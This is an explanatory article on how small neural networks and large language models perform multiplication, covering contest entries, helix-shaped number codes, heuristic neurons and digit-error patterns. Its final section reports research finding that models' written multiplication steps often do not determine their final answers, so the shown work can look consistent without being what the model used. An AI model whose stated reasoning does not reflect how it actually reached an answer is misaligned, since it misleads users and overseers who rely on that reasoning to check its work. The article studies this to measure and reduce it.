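Each step includes an addition, a comparison with p and a subtraction, all across up to 2,048 bits. The network has about 10.7 million parameters and learns from sampled steps, so it has to generalise to numbers and primes it hasn't seen. There are too many possible inputs to check them all, and errors build up over the calculation, so the designer has to keep them extremely rare. With one error per 20,000 steps, a chain of 2,048 steps is right only about 90% of the time.

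The network's reported score on the public problems is perfect, but an earlier version got only 73% in tier 9. That version was trained on primes close to 1,024 bits and failed on all 22 problems with one prime of about 1,020 bits. Another network built around the same formula, *bitserial-modmul-v2*, passes tests on random inputs in the lower tiers but, like the Neural GPU, makes mistakes on structured inputs such as powers of two.

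The contest is much harder without a hand-written procedure. *modmul-tier3* uses one transformer to give the answer directly for primes below 512 and another to write out intermediate steps for primes up to 16 bits. It reaches only tier 3. Its designer found it very hard to train a network to multiply five-digit numbers in a single step, as Bai and colleagues did with four-digit numbers.

### Whose algorithm is it?

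Entrants disagree about whether the rules allow a learned step inside a hand-written loop. The designer of *horner_rnn* argues that they do, citing the rule that "A model trained to internally implement an algorithm is permitted". The loop only supplies bits and keeps the current state, while the network does the doubling, adding and comparing. The designer reports that accuracy with random weights is at most 2% in every tier.

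The opposing argument relies on the rest of that rule, which forbids writing the same algorithm into the program by hand. *Certified-Cell Ladder*, an entry with about 500,000 parameters, has six trained cells for operations such as adding and shifting blocks of eight bits. A fixed program uses them to multiply by repeated doubling and adding. The designer acknowledges that this program is hand-written, and that the rules allow a loop that feeds in the input but prohibit "by-construction arithmetic algorithms". The organisers hadn't ruled on such entries when the designer packaged this one.

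Giving the cells random weights shows that the program needs them, but not that they have learned to multiply. A calculator would also fail if someone scrambled its AND gates, even though the gates themselves don't contain a procedure for multiplying. The distinction is especially clear in *Certified-Cell Ladder*, where the program runs each cell on every possible input when it loads, saves the results, and from then on only looks them up.

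Tao's announcement allows weights that nobody trained, which makes the dispute slightly odd. The contest can therefore accept a network that encodes multiplication cleverly but has learned nothing. Papailiopoulos's test for transformers that add is more useful for judging whether a network has learned to multiply. It requires the surrounding loop to work unchanged for a different task when the network has different weights.

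Papazov and colleagues' loop meets the standard because the same cycle of reading, writing and moving also works for addition. The 37,767-parameter entry does not, because a program that makes two Montgomery passes and then subtracts p is useful for little besides modular multiplication. *horner_rnn* partly meets it. Its loop would suit other tasks that process a number bit by bit, but it already breaks multiplication into the right steps. By this standard, the networks that passed the 1,000-digit tests learned the schoolbook procedure from an expert's recorded actions, while the smallest contest entry learned a few tables for a procedure its designers already had.

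## Whether large language models multiply in the same way

A large language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. It has billions of parameters, and multiplication examples make up a tiny part of its training data. Many models also process numbers in chunks of digits. Meta's open Llama 3 models have a single token for every whole number of up to three digits, so they can produce 888 from 24 × 37 without handling digits, columns or carries separately.

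### How many digits current models can multiply

Language models used to be poor at multiplication. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, got 43% of three-digit multiplication problems right and 5% of five-digit ones. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit problems without written reasoning, but even the most capable models still can't solve five-digit ones.

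*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a higher limit. In its tests, frontier models multiplied numbers of up to eight digits correctly more than half the time, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four digits, and every model failed at 15. These results are hard to reconcile with a limit below five digits unless the models wrote out some steps.

The best scores come from *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of 67 models, last updated on 15 June 2026. Each model multiplied seven pairs of numbers, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. These scores are weak evidence of general skill, because most of the seven problems use digits in counting order, such as 12,345 × 6,789, and probably appear in training text. Some models may also have worked through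 the steps before answering.

No published test appears to break down direct answers by number of digits for the frontier models released since June. Outside researchers usually cannot examine the internal states of such models, so the evidence about how language models do arithmetic comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems right, respectively.

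The models' internal code for a number is close to a helix, a number line combined with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the code for a number a with nine functions, a itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods T:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The period-2 part separates even numbers from odd ones, and the period-10 circle gives the units digit. The first three periods match those in Bai and colleagues' digit codes, including the two that form the pentagonal prism. Small multiplying networks and language models therefore both have circular number codes.

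The models seem to add by rotation, as the small networks for remainders do. For 37 + 48, each unit is 36° on the period-10 circle, so the two numbers sit at 252° and 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for the units digit 5. On the period-100 circle, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 133.2° and 172.8°, which add up to 306°, the angle for 85. This method needs no carry from the units to the tens, because the period-100 circle represents both digits together.

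Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses this code. They gave it a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the internal state for that number with a fitted code for the right one, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. They did the same for multiplication by 1.5, using even numbers:

| What replaces the state | Rise for a + b | Rise for a × 1.5 |
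|---|---|---|
| The full state for the right number | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| The helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| The main directions of variation in the states | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the full state and does much better than the polynomial. For multiplication by 1.5, it has only 66% and is barely better than the polynomial, so the model must be using information that the helix leaves out. Rotation also suits this task less well, because 2 and 12 have the same position at periods 2, 5 and 10, but 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 12 × 1.5 = 18, which end in different digits.

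The account of addition is also incomplete. In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last position, feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

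### Thousands of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied nearly the same models but came to a different conclusion. They examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 do all four arithmetic operations, and argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb.

The experiments used only problems in which both factors and the answer are single tokens, which limits products in Llama3-8B to about 1,000. Only about 7,000 ordered pairs of nonzero factors have a product that small, so the model may have seen many of them in training. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long multiplication.

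In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of these 16 layers are enough for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues counted a unit as following a simple rule if the problems that activate it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation follow a rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180".

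Each unit slightly raises the scores of many possible answers, and the right answer ends up with the highest total score. For 24 × 37, three rules could be enough, because 888 is the only number between 850 and 900 that is a multiple of 8 and ends in 8.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching units off. Removing all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually lowered accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 units from each layer that had rules applying to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero. Removing randomly chosen units from the same important set lowered accuracy much less.

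For addition, the two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that reads the period-2 part of a helix will respond to even numbers, and one that reads the number line will respond to a range, so a helix would look much like a bag of rules if examined one unit at a time. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with values calculated from the helices, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. The remaining disagreement is over whether the units' combined support for an answer follows a single formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a formula for addition but not for multiplication, so the rules of thumb are the better-supported account of how these models find small products.

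### What the training data reward

Neither study found a carry passing from column to column, or anything like the ring of carries in Satariyan and colleagues' network. One reason is that numbers written as single tokens have no columns. The training data is probably another. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that models' arithmetic accuracy was closely related to how often the input numbers appeared in text. GPT-3, for example, was poor at adding large numbers but could add ones likely to appear in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321.

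A rule of thumb that works for common numbers prevents most of the arithmetic errors a model would make on ordinary text. Long carries are rare in such text, so learning a systematic way to carry would lower the loss very little. When a network is trained on four-digit products, the loss stays high until the network gets the middle digits right, which depend on carries.

This explains how the large and small networks can differ even though both use circular codes. But training data that rewards carrying doesn't ensure that a network learns to carry, since Bai and colleagues' directly trained network saw only multiplication problems and still failed. The explanation also needs a test that varies the share of long products in ordinary text while keeping the network and tokens the same.

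Nikankin and colleagues looked for another method earlier in Pythia-6.9B's training, between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and found no sign of one. At each checkpoint, the rules that remained at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of all the rules' contribution to performance. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, similarly argue that models learn shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit, starting with the simplest. Starting with the simplest doesn't alone rule out learning an algorithm later, since Satariyan and colleagues' network also began with the easiest digits and went on to learn most of the others.

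### Errors that small networks don't make

Small networks learn the first and last digits of a product early. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that three language models from 2023 could produce the first digit but often not the last, even though the last digit depends on just one partial product. They gave each model two worked examples and ran it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. For two five-digit factors, the models gave the right digit these average probabilities:

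| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit when given all the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The first digit usually follows from the rough size of the factors, but the last digit is harder to explain. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, the Llama models most often ended the answer where the sixth digit should have been, so some of the low probabilities may reflect answers of the wrong length rather than an inability to multiply 2 by 2. Each figure is an average over only ten problems, and the models are old, but the pattern clearly differs from that of the small networks.

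*Close enough?* (2026) found a different kind of error in one model. When the model got a digit wrong, the wrong digit was usually odd if the right digit was odd and even if it was even. This was true of 94% of wrong tens digits in products of one- and two-digit numbers, and of 91% of wrong hundreds digits in products of two three-digit numbers, where accuracy was only 26.5%. Chance would give about 45%.

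An output digit is odd exactly when its running sum is odd, so the model seems to work out the sum's parity more reliably than the digit itself. In Satariyan and colleagues' network, by contrast, wrong digits are nearly always off by one and so have the wrong parity. The two models must therefore differ in at least part of how they produce digits.

Separate circular codes could explain the language model's errors. If the period-2 part is right but the period-5 circle is off by one corner, the digit will be wrong by 4 or 6. Counting how often each size of error occurs would test this. Gemma, a Google model family that also reads numbers digit by digit, doesn't show the pattern, however.

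### When the answer ignores the written rows

Language models can also write out long multiplication, but their answer doesn't always come from the rows they write. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (September 2026) with about 3,000 products of two-digit numbers. The models had to follow a fixed layout. For 39 × 44, they write 156 and 1560, add them, and give 1716 as the final answer.

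Hong and colleagues interrupted the model after it had written the rows and changed one of them by up to 9 in either direction. If 156 becomes 159, a model that adds the rows should write 1719, while one that gets its answer some other way may still write 1716. They changed each row in turn, and counted the rows as used if the sum matched the altered rows exactly in at least one of the two tests. They also checked whether the rows in the original, unaltered text added up to the final answer:

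| | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows used, and they add up | 12.2% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Rows used, but they don't add up | 26.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Rows not used, but they add up | 7.9% | 15.8% | 23.6% |
| Rows not used, and they don't add up | 53.7% | 23.8% | 10.2% |
| Right final answers | 34.7% | 62.9% | 76.3% |

In the third row of the table, the written work looks perfectly consistent, but the answer doesn't seem to depend on it. This happened in almost a quarter of Qwen3-8B's solutions. Llama3.1-8B's figures also suggest that it has a second way of reaching the answer. Its written rows added up to its final answer in only 20.1% of cases, yet 34.7% of its answers were right. So in at least 14.6% of problems, its answer was right even though its rows didn't add up to it, unless the scoring program misread the layout.

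Hong and colleagues attribute answers that don't follow the rows to direct recall from memory. The test doesn't establish this, because the original problem is still in the text and the model could compute the product again. A model that adds the altered rows incorrectly also counts as not using them, which could explain many of the cases in which Llama3.1-8B's rows don't add up.

They also trained linear probes to predict the result of the test from a model's internal state just before it writes the sum. The probes were 83–91% accurate on held-out data. Because the probes might only detect whether the model gets the problem right, Hong and colleagues compared their scores in cases where the test result and the correctness of the answer differ. In Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.585 for wrong answers that followed the rows and 0.340 for right answers that didn't. The gap was smaller in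 Gemma2-9B, 0.595 against 0.496.

The attention analysis is less convincing. It measures how strongly five selected heads attend to the written rows while the model produces the sum. Its classification matched the row-changing test for 78% of problems in Gemma2-9B, 73% in Llama3.1-8B and 65% in Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, labelling every problem "rows used" would do just as well, matching the test 66% of the time.

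A larger model relied less on its written rows. Qwen3-14B got 80.5% of the products right, but its sums followed altered rows in only 45.6% of cases, compared with 66.3% for Qwen3-8B. A model that can find more of the products without the rows may need them less, but this comparison covers only two models.

Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their written work agree more closely with the probe's reading of their internal calculation. With the best method for each model, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 81.4% in Gemma2-9B, from 76.3% to 84.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.7% to 46.0% in Llama3.1-8B. Among problems that moved towards agreement, changing the rows altered the output for 72% after training, up from 29% before. Some of that increase comes from selecting problems that had changed, and the increase over the whole test set was smaller. The training still seems to have made the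 models use a procedure that they had often written out without following.
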